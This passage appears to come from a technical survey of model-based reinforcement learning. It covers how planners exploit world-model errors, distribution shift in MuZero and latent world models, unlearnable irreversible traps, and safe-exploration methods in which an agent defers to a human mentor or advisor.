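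A model can also accurately evaluate policies that haven't been optimized against it. *WoVR+* (2026) ran two robot policies on three tasks, 120 times each in a learned model and 120 times on the real robot. Across the six combinations, success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97. The policies had not yet been trained in the model, so they had had no chance to exploit its errors. An earlier version, *WoVR* (2026), warns that training a policy in such a model can produce false signals of success, because the policy moves into situations that the model predicts badly.

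### What replanning and new data can correct

A common reply is that a planner does not need accurate long-range predictions if it replans after every action. *HaM-World* makes this argument and estimates that such planners need accurate predictions for only about 3 to 12 steps.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) measured the benefit of replanning. With a small search, removing replanning lowered the success rate from 89.6% to 61.8% on PointMaze, a navigation task, and from 36.1% to 12.5% on Push-T. A single plan from a much larger search succeeded in 67.4% of Push-T attempts. With the same total amount of search, planning once solved 70 of 144 Push-T tasks and replanning solved 52, so the benefit of replanning depends on the task.

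New data can correct the model. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeatedly running the agent in the real environment, recording what happens, retraining the model, and improving the controller inside it. Model exploitation makes this cycle efficient because the agent tends toward behavior that the model overrates, so it collects data where the model most needs correcting.

In the throwing example, about six of the 1,000 simulated throws score higher than carrying the glass. If each real failure corrected only the score of the throw that failed, the robot would go back to carrying after breaking about six glasses. This is a reasonable way to learn with a supply of cheap glasses. If there is only one glass, the first throw breaks it before the model can be corrected.

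Replanning can prevent an irreversible mistake only if the agent sees a warning sign while it can still act on it. A robot that pushes a glass towards the edge of a table one centimeter at a time can stop if it sees the glass sliding further than predicted, but a robot that throws the glass cannot change the plan after letting go. The number of actions between observations matters for the same reason. In LeWorldModel's published tests, the agent carried out 25 actions between observations, so it could not have noticed a warning sign after the first action until it had completed the other 24.

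With some traps, the first observation that contradicts the model comes after the agent is already trapped. In the example based on Lobel and Parr's proof, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, as the model predicts, until it falls into the state with no exit. Replanning at every step does not help, because each new plan relies on the same model, and every observation so far has agreed with it. The agent has a 63% chance of being trapped within 100 steps.

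## What happens when a learned model must judge behaviour it was not trained on?

Search is most useful when it finds a plan better than anything the agent has done before, but the world model has little or no data about such plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that planning can improve on recorded behavior by comparing alternatives, but only if the model is accurate enough outside its training data. Planning therefore creates a distribution shift, a difference between what the model learned from and what it has to predict. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that planners that learn from expert recordings adjust their actions only to improve the predicted result, with nothing to keep those actions close to what the experts did.

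Distribution shift can also come from the surroundings, for example if the lighting changes or an object is heavier than before. An agent cannot avoid this kind of shift by sticking to familiar actions.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

A model can fail when its training data include a situation and an action separately but never together. Suppose the robot has often carried a glass slowly and often swung its empty arm fast, but has never moved fast while holding a glass.

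Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain why training may not teach a model what such a combination does. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let π be the policy that produced the data. With a finite number of actions, the data then show the next state s′ with probability

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ(a) π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a)

If π carries the glass slowly 99% of the time, a model that ignores the action and always predicts the result of carrying it slowly will be correct on about 99% of the recorded steps, so training does little to correct it. But a planner has to compare different actions from the same state, and this model predicts the same result for all of them.

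Nam and colleagues tested this with Push-T, a block-pushing task. In the expert recordings, an agent far from the block almost always moves towards it. The researchers had a model trained on these recordings plan for Avoid-T, in which the agent must keep away from the block. The model performed poorly, although the physics were the same and every position and movement was familiar on its own. In regions where the experts had behaved uniformly, its predictions also changed less when the action changed.

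The researchers built eight such variants of four tasks and found failures in several families of world models. Models that received the true positions of objects instead of images also did worse on the new tasks, so poor vision cannot be the only cause.

### Testing MuZero's model on other policies

The most detailed study of this problem in MuZero is by He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without chance events, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent at several stages of training and compared its model with the actual environment. For a sequence of h actions, they measured

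error = | Σ(k = 0 to h − 1) γ^k (rₖ − uₖ) |

where rₖ is the real reward at step k, uₖ is the reward the model predicts, and γ is the discount factor. This is a fair test of MuZero, whose model only has to get rewards, values and policies right.

The model made errors even about the agent's own behavior. These errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest ones tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model was trained on horizons of these same lengths.

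He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This held in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. It seemed to become clearer with more training, which they suggest is because the agent's behavior had become less varied.

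Many of those sequences are ones that no sensible agent would choose, so errors about them might not matter. To test more relevant behaviour, the researchers used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Models were most accurate when evaluating the policy from their own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

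He et al. conclude that if the model does not predict a high value for a better policy, searching deeper will not find that policy. MuZero can still improve gradually, because each new policy produces real games that correct the model before the next improvement.

### Searching without the policy prior

MuZero's policy prior normally guides its search, but He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same prior. Instead of using MuZero's learned values, they ended each simulated trial with random actions inside the model, as MC-AIXI-CTW does. They made these changes so that the results would depend mainly on the world model.

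| | Search without the prior | Search with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works partly, but far less well than with the true model | Better than the prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

Running more simulated trials soon made up for the missing prior with the true model but not with the learned one, so the prior must do more than save computation. He et al. explain that the prior learns to match the agent's own behavior, and that the model is most accurate for that behavior. By favoring familiar actions, the prior keeps the search away from many of the model's errors. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, they found that simulated trials that followed the prior had smaller errors than those that did not.

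This protects an agent from some traps, because a disastrous plan that the model overrates will often be unfamiliar too. The prior also keeps out good plans that are unfamiliar, and it measures how usual an action is rather than how safe. If someone has just mopped the kitchen floor, the robot's prior will still favor its usual route, even though the floor is slippery.

He and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to agents with other training targets, such as those that also learn to predict observations. They tested only three environments, all deterministic and fully visible to the agent. In all three, the complete MuZero, with its learned values, played much better with search than by following the prior alone. The researchers could not attribute the whole gain to the world model, because some may come from the learned values. They speculate that the model helps mainly by giving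 MuZero a better internal representation of values and policies.

### How much search adds during and after training

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind had earlier measured how much MuZero depends on search at different times. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), they trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Ms. Pac-Man, Go on a small board, and control of simulated robots. They scored each version on a scale from 0%, for an untrained policy, to 100%, for the full MuZero.

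| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead, for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit comes during training, when real trials continue to correct the model. In a separate comparison that left out Go, search after training added 7.4 percentage points. But with 625 simulated trials per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the 50 or fewer normally used in these tasks.

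Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with an exact simulator, but this raised the median score by only about 2 points. The true model had a much larger advantage in the experiments by He and colleagues. The difference may arise because Hamrick and colleagues tested fully trained agents and kept the prior and the learned values, which left less for search to improve.

An exact simulator did not help when the search ignored the prior. Hamrick and colleagues tried breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, has five actions, so five simulated trials try each one once. The agent then takes the action whose next position has the highest learned value. It did far worse this way than by following the prior alone. The simulator predicted each next position correctly, so the learned values must have been wrong for positions that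 follow unlikely actions. A planner that stops its simulated trials early and relies on learned values can therefore choose a bad plan even if its world model is perfect.

The researchers also tested whether search helps in new surroundings by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and then moving them to unfamiliar ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulated trials, but more trials made performance worse. Search helped more with the exact simulator, but the agents still performed well below the level they would have reached by training on the new mazes.

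### Small changes and large losses in 2026

Newer world models that plan towards an image of the goal are also sensitive to unfamiliar situations. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes and colleagues trained three such models on expert recordings of Push-T and then changed the test conditions. Each goal was taken from 25 steps after the starting position in the same recording, so it was always reachable.

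| Test condition | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts and goals from expert play | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Starts and goals from random play | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Random play, agent a different shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Random play, agent a different size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Random play, background a different color | 6% | 6% | 10% |

The background color has no effect on how the block moves. LeWorldModel performed better on green backgrounds than on most other colors, probably because the normal game already contains a green target. Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular color contrasts. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance. After ten rounds of training, one of its models reached 77.2% success on familiar colors but only 13.4% on new ones.

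Maes and colleagues also examined whether they could use prediction error to identify plans that would fail. They compared the errors in successful and failed attempts, with 256 attempts in each of four conditions ranging from expert training data to random play with many visual changes. Average error rose as conditions became less familiar, but within each condition, successful and failed attempts had largely the same range of errors. An agent therefore cannot assume that a plan is safe just because its model's errors are small.

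Bigger models do not necessarily solve the problem. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners on robot tasks whose goals lay 16 to 53 control steps away. The models ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps ahead. Neither making the predictor 81 times larger nor training it on longer simulated trials extended this range.

### Keeping the search close to the data

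Many of these planners have no policy prior and start from random actions. Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-JEPA* that random actions are unnatural for a four-legged robot with eight joints. The recordings show coordinated steps, but the planner sends unrelated commands to every joint, which makes the robot twitch. Across four simpler tasks, planning this way reached 87% of goals 20 steps away and 42% of goals 80 steps away.

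Their remedy is to change what the planner searches over:

1. A neural network learns to compress each recorded sequence of four actions into a short code, called a skill. Training pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve.
2. The world model learns to predict the effect of a skill instead of the effect of raw actions.
3. The planner draws skills from the same bell curve, and a decoder turns the chosen ones into actions that resemble the recordings for the present state.

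Success on the distant goals rose from 42% to 62%. In AntMaze, the task with the four-legged robot, success on goals two maze cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%.

Couso Coddou and colleagues prove a bound that shows why this helps. For a given state, let q be the distribution of skills in the training data, p the distribution that the planner first draws from, and B the largest possible prediction error. Then

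average error under p ≤ average error under q + B × √(½ KL(q‖p))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the divergence is 0.02, the planner's first samples can add at most 10% of B to the average error. If it is 2, the added term is as large as B and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound covers only a single prediction and the planner's first samples, so it doesn't directly apply once the search moves towards plans with better scores.

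A policy can also supply the candidate actions. Alrasheed and colleagues took a robot policy that reads images and instructions, had it propose eight actions, and used a world model to choose among them. The success rate across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%.

But a learned policy does not always keep the search near the training data. TD-MPC2 is a planner whose policy learns to choose actions with high predicted value, whereas MuZero's prior learns to match its search results. When Maes and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 only on recordings, its policy soon led to situations far from those recorded, and the planner solved 12% of Push-T tasks. TD-MPC2 did well on other control tasks when it could keep collecting new experience during training.

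### Correcting the model during a task

Another approach is to update the model while the agent acts. In *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans, takes a short block of actions, compares the result with the model's prediction, adjusts the model slightly and plans again. Each adjustment uses the five most recent observations and changes only a small part of the network.

This nearly doubled success in pushing blocks of unfamiliar shapes. In unfamiliar mazes, one planner's success rate rose from 53.3% to 66.0%, or to 78.7% when the researchers updated an earlier layer of the network. The method had less effect when they turned certain objects red, probably because the model used color to distinguish the movable block from the fixed target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small adjustments may not make up for features missing from the original training.

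A model that learns only from the agent's own actions may also stay wrong about all the others, as Leike showed for AIXI. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this with a method called OpTTA. It adjusts the model to minimize

prediction error on recent observations + α × predicted distance to the goal

The second term, weighted by α, averages the predicted distance over the planner's candidate plans. This term makes the model more optimistic, while the first keeps it consistent with what the agent has observed. If the agent acts on an optimistic prediction, it either gets closer to the goal or observes something that corrects the model.

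Mete and colleagues compared OpTTA with a fixed model and with AdaJEPA's method, which uses only the first term. Temporal straightening, in the table below, is another way to train a world model.

| World model and change | Fixed model | Prediction error only | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Push-T, distorted images | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| LeWorldModel, robot arm, distorted images | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
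| LeWorldModel, two-room navigation, distorted images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, distorted images | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Temporal straightening, Push-T, distorted images | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Temporal straightening, Push-T, new colors | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| Temporal straightening, new block shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Temporal straightening, maze with changed physics | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |

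On average, OpTTA raised success by 13.5 percentage points and the prediction-only method by 6.9. Both lowered success in the two-room task, and the researchers could not explain why. When they reversed the sign of the second term to make the model pessimistic, success in one Push-T test fell from OpTTA's 76.0% to 32.7%, below the 44.7% for the prediction-only method.

The agents in these tests could replan up to 30 times, so a mistaken attempt usually wasted only some time. Optimism is riskier near a trap because it makes the agent more likely to try an action it has little information about.

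### Evidence that models can go beyond their data

A learned model can remain useful for planning after some changes in physics. In separate tests, Wang and colleagues reduced the mass of an agent in a maze to a fifth and made it lose speed much faster. Their two planners, using the same fixed model, succeeded in 82.7% and 84.0% of attempts under normal physics and in 76% to 82% after these changes. They suggest that the model could infer the new physics from the last three images it received. Couso Coddou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which planning worked better in new situations than policies trained on the same recordings.

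The strongest counterexample comes from a real robot. *World Action Planner* (2026) adapted a world model to the robot's surroundings using only ten recordings, all of failed attempts. The model could then predict what a successful placement of a can would look like, although its training had included none. It could do this even for a purple can absent from the ten recordings. *World Action Planner* reports success rates of 70% and 60% on two tasks for which the model had ten exploratory recordings to learn from.

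The system also uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, so the world model may not fully explain the results. Even so, the results show that a model can learn from failures to predict a success it has never observed, although the robot first had to fail ten times.

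## Can an agent learn about irreversible mistakes without making them?

The robot from the earlier examples is now in a corridor with two identical doors. One leads to a charging room, where it will earn a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The other leads to a stairwell, where it will fall, never get out and earn nothing. The charging room may be on the left or on the right, and everything the robot has observed so far is equally likely in both cases.

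The robot's world model therefore gives each case a weight of 1/2, and each door has an expected reward of 0.5 per step. More simulated trials would estimate this number more precisely, but they wouldn't give the robot a reason to prefer one door. In the Tiger problem, MC-AIXI-CTW could plan to listen before opening a door. Here, the robot can only learn which case is true by going through a door, and by then it is too late to use the information.

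The errors in the previous two sections came from wrong model predictions. This model is accurate about everything the robot has seen, and its uncertainty about the doors is justified.

### Why no algorithm can learn the right door

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show a limit on all learning algorithms. The usual measure of learning is regret, the difference between the reward of the best policy for the actual environment and the reward the agent gets. Suppose an algorithm sends the robot left with probability p and right otherwise. Its expected regret per step is 1 − p if the charging room is on the left and p if it is on the right. These sum to 1, so the regret is at least 1/2 in one of the two environments. Waiting in the corridor earns nothing, so its regret per step is 1 in both.

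An agent choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts can spend ten pulls finding out which is better and lose at most 10% of a 100-pull game, or 0.1% of a 10,000-pull game. A set of environments is learnable if some method makes the average regret per step approach zero as the horizon grows. With the two doors, the average regret stays at 1/2 or more in one environment for any horizon.

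A prior, the weights an agent gives to possible environments before it has any experience, is also unlearnable in general if it contains traps, but there are exceptions. If the corridor had a window onto the stairwell, the robot could learn which door to avoid without any risk. Checking whether a prior allows this kind of safe learning is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

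Whether a door counts as a trap in this sense also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides what is behind each door after the robot has chosen. Then there is only one possible environment, and no policy can earn more than 0.5 per step on average. The robot falls down the stairs just as often, but it has no regret and nothing to learn.

Some researchers assume that there are no traps. Others often divide the agent's life into episodes and reset the environment after each one. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for either setting tend to explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

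### What Theorem 3 assumes

Theorem 3, the 2011 result on MC-AIXI-CTW's average reward, assumes there are no traps. It applies to environments whose next response depends only on the last n cycles, by a fixed rule, and it requires them to be ergodic. Veness and colleagues call such an environment ergodic if some policy makes every possible stretch of n cycles keep recurring forever, with probability 1. The corridor is not ergodic, because a robot in the stairwell will never see the charging room.

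The theorem covers an agent that plans over its whole remaining life. As that life gets longer, the agent's average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average in the actual environment. The proof has three steps:

1. Treat every possible stretch of n cycles as a state. The environment then becomes an ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states.
2. Use an earlier result by Hutter that some series of policies, one for each length of life, approaches the best average in every environment of this kind.
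3. Use a second result by Hutter that if any such series exists, an agent that maximizes expected reward under its weighted mixture of models also approaches the best average.

The second step of the proof needs ergodicity. No series of policies does well in both versions of the corridor, so the second step fails there, and the third step depends on it. Ergodicity also explains why average reward is a reasonable measure. If an agent wastes 1,000 cycles of a million-cycle life on mistakes it can recover from, its average falls by at most 0.1% of the reward range, whereas one fall down the stairs affects every later cycle.

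Even without traps, the theorem does not strictly apply to MC-AIXI-CTW. It assumes a countable set of models, whereas context tree weighting mixes over a continuous range of probabilities. Veness and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that a finely spaced list of probabilities would behave almost identically. MC-AIXI-CTW's short planning horizon also departs from the theorem's assumptions.

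### A prior that prevents exploration

An agent that expects traps everywhere may learn nothing about them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of initial weights that makes AIXI keep to one policy because it expects endless punishment for anything else.

Let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture of environments, and let π be any policy that a program can compute. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. The new prior combines them as

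ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. The share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected value of departing from π is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), and AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

If ε is 0.01, AIXI assigns about 99% probability to any departure from its policy leading to permanent punishment. It will keep to a policy worth only 0.02 per step, even if another action would bring a reward of 1 forever. In Leike and Hutter's example of guessing the bits of a sequence, AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior may get only a third right, when random guessing would get half.

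They consider such priors unnatural, but it is hard to say exactly what makes a prior natural. AIXI's weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and in some languages a strange environment has a very short description. One could require that short programs translate between the chosen language and a standard one. But when ε is 0.01, the translation in one direction needs only seven extra bits, and someone still has to choose the standard language.

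An agent has no permanent punishment to fear when exploring if its prior contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and its horizon keeps growing. In a world with traps, the agent may be right to be cautious, but it cannot tell from its observations whether its caution is justified.

### Exploration that eventually destroys the agent

Exploration prevents an agent from getting stuck in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one remedy. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. An agent that explores enough can become asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment it eventually does as well as possible from the situation it is in by then.

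Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to approach zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over time approach zero. Leike and Hutter listed the strong version as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves it if its planning horizon is bounded.

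Both versions measure performance from the agent's present position. Once the robot has fallen down the stairs, it is acting optimally because nothing it could do from there would get more reward. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a weaker requirement than low regret, because regret also includes the reward the robot lost by falling.

Even this weaker requirement is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world could usually find a way. The proof runs as follows:

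1. Suppose the agent stops trying some sequence of actions after a certain number of attempts, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give it the maximum reward forever after one more attempt.
3. In that environment, the agent would miss this reward forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable sequence of actions again and again, including any that could destroy it.

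If each attempt carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, its chance of survival falls towards zero with repeated attempts, as in the earlier example of the robot's 1,024 real trials.

The theorem assumes that the actual environment never offers the agent nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time keep trying everything even without this assumption. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about dangers that remain accessible a fixed share of the time.

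One of the three researchers met the problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A person can't settle every such question by trying it, because some of the attempts would be fatal.

AIXI does not have to settle every question about its environment. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives any. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start and returning to the first if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a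 reward falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. The agent may have given up too early, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given the consequences of exhaustive exploration.

### Where knowledge of traps can come from

An agent that has to avoid a trap on its first encounter needs information from elsewhere, and general regularities are one source. Physical laws are the same in every room, so a robot that has seen a cup and a plate break can predict what will happen to a vase it has never dropped. Most effects of an action are also local and fade with time. A small object often behaves like a larger one, so an engineer can learn how a bridge would fail by testing a scale model to destruction.

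In the corridor, a regularity helps only if it makes one version of the environment more likely than the other. For example, if stairwells in other buildings are usually next to the outside wall, the robot can use the position of the doors. It can also learn from records of robots that fell, as long as those robots faced similar choices.

People rely on all these sources, but researchers disagree about how humanity has avoided destroying itself. One view is that humanity has learned in a forgiving environment. One person or a small group can rarely cause a disaster for everyone, so humanity can survive many individual mistakes and later generations learn from them. Evolution ran for billions of years without producing a gene that destroyed all life. On this view, each stage of learning also prepares humanity for a more dangerous one. When Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might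 set off a reaction throughout the atmosphere, physicists already knew enough to recognize that specific danger.

The opposing view emphasizes thinking over trial and error. Its main example is CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. People also couldn't learn to avoid nuclear war by trial and error. Evolution is less reassuring than it seems, because most species have gone extinct, and the survival of some life would be little consolation if humans died out.

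Supporters of the learning view reply that knowledge passed down from earlier generations was itself learned. They also argue that governments acted on CFCs only after damage had become apparent, and that CFCs never gave a small group an easy way to destroy humanity. The timing supports both sides. Chemists used a model to predict the damage in 1974, and the United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978. Countries agreed on an international treaty in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, when the loss was still largely reversible.

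Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. Learning is more than blind trial and error, because an agent does not have to test actions that its beliefs already rule out. But critics point out that beliefs are rarely so definite. An agent that uses Thompson sampling and gives a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial would have a 5% chance of starting one each time it sampled. Defenders answer that a better algorithm could first discard unlikely hypotheses under which its current policy would do badly, though this protects the agent only if those hypotheses are false.

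The two sides also want different things from a theory. In the two-door example, supporters of the thinking view would give up on guarantees that hold in every environment and have the agent act on the best available prior. Their opponents object that this does not explain why intelligence works so well in the actual world. They look for a property of the world that lets an agent learn enough about each danger before meeting it.

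An agent can start with a set of actions known to be safe. It explores using only those actions, learns which others are safe, adds them to the set and repeats. This works as long as safe actions reveal enough about dangerous ones. In the corridor, the process stops at once, because neither door is known to be safe and no other action gives the agent information about them.

### Delegating to an advisor

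Someone who already knows which door to use can solve the robot's problem. Kosoy notes that people must already have the knowledge needed for any task they can perform. Much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, which makes it difficult to give to a machine. In her method, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and observe both the advisor's action and what follows.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes a possible environment, with finitely many states and actions, and how the advisor would behave in it. Kosoy assumes that one of these hypotheses is true. She also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every state, its chance of taking an action that is best in the long run is above some fixed minimum. The advisor can otherwise be quite poor at the task.

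The agent regularly samples a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it delegates the decision to the advisor.

Suppose the robot samples the hypothesis that the charging room is on the left. Under the other hypothesis, the advisor would never go left, so the robot delegates. The advisor goes left, which rules out the other hypothesis. The robot has solved the problem with one request for help, without needing to find out what the stairwell is like.

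Kosoy proves bounds on both regret and the number of requests. For a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the bound on average regret per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of requests, except in rare cases, grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth and the robot makes about ten times as many requests, so the share of steps spent on requests falls to about a thousandth of what it was.

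Both bounds get worse quickly as the list of hypotheses grows. Going from ten hypotheses to 1,000 multiplies each bound by at least 1,000. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance, and the guarantee does not apply if the true environment is missing from the list.

### Learning from a mentor in any computable environment

Cohen and colleagues drop the assumption of a short list of environments. Their agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment and a list of policies that its mentor might be following. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by watching. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring approaches zero.

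Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The guarantee requires a bounded planning horizon and doesn't specify how long this takes. It also doesn't rule out traps. If Mentee falls down the stairs, it still satisfies the guarantee because the mentor could do no better from there. They acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it may still enter a trap when it acts on its own model.

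In the experiment, the agents moved around a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor in an average of about 6.7% of steps.

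A mentor can be more useful than a supervisor who only blocks dangerous actions. Some disasters require a long and unusual series of actions, and a supervisor may not recognize where those actions are leading. A mentor can avoid such disasters just by never doing anything so unusual.

### Assuming the worst about anything unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add protection for when the agent acts alone. Their agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then follows the policy

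argmax(π) min(ν) V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in world model ν, and the minimum is over the models it has kept. In other words, it judges each policy by its worst result in any of these models.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples a world model and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the sampled policy's value in that model exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin. It also defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

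In the limit, this agent also does at least as well as its mentor from the same position, and the probability of asking again approaches zero. The additional result concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a robot falling down a flight of stairs. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the initial weight of the true environment, and c compares w with the weight of a second environment, which is identical until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

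The dogmatic prior made AIXI needlessly timid by giving it a belief that experience could not correct. In this proof, the same kind of belief keeps the agent away from a real trap. As long as E has not happened, the two environments predict the same observations, so experience cannot reduce the weight of the second one relative to the first. If β is high enough, the second environment almost certainly stays among those the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

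The designer doesn't have to know what E is, as long as the agent's class of models is large enough to include one that can detect E. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise the weight of the true environment, which reduces the pessimism needed.

The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however high β is. But it will also avoid unprecedented events that would be good, unless the mentor causes them first. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long learning takes, and their method is practical only for very simple classes of models.

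### How much help is enough?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove limits for an agent that runs for a fixed number of steps, T. At each step, the agent sees a description of its situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all T steps. It never observes the probabilities.

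The agent can apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. If x and x′ describe two situations, using the mentor's action for x′ in x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed number L. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

They show that this is not enough. Suppose situations lie on a line with 10,000 sections, the right action in each section is independent of the others, and the mentor always knows it. If the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will make about 450,000 wrong choices. With L = 1, a wrong choice has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000. In general, if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero, catastrophe becomes almost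 certain in the worst case, even with a perfect mentor.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent asks for help at random times, and also whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has not yet taken in a similar enough situation. As T grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

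How fast this happens depends on n, the number of quantities that describe a situation. The bound on the share of steps with a request shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n + 2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Quantities describing a situation | 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

With ten quantities, the bound reaches 10% only after 10^42 steps. A real agent might need far less help than the bound allows, but the theorem guarantees very little for a robot with a camera.

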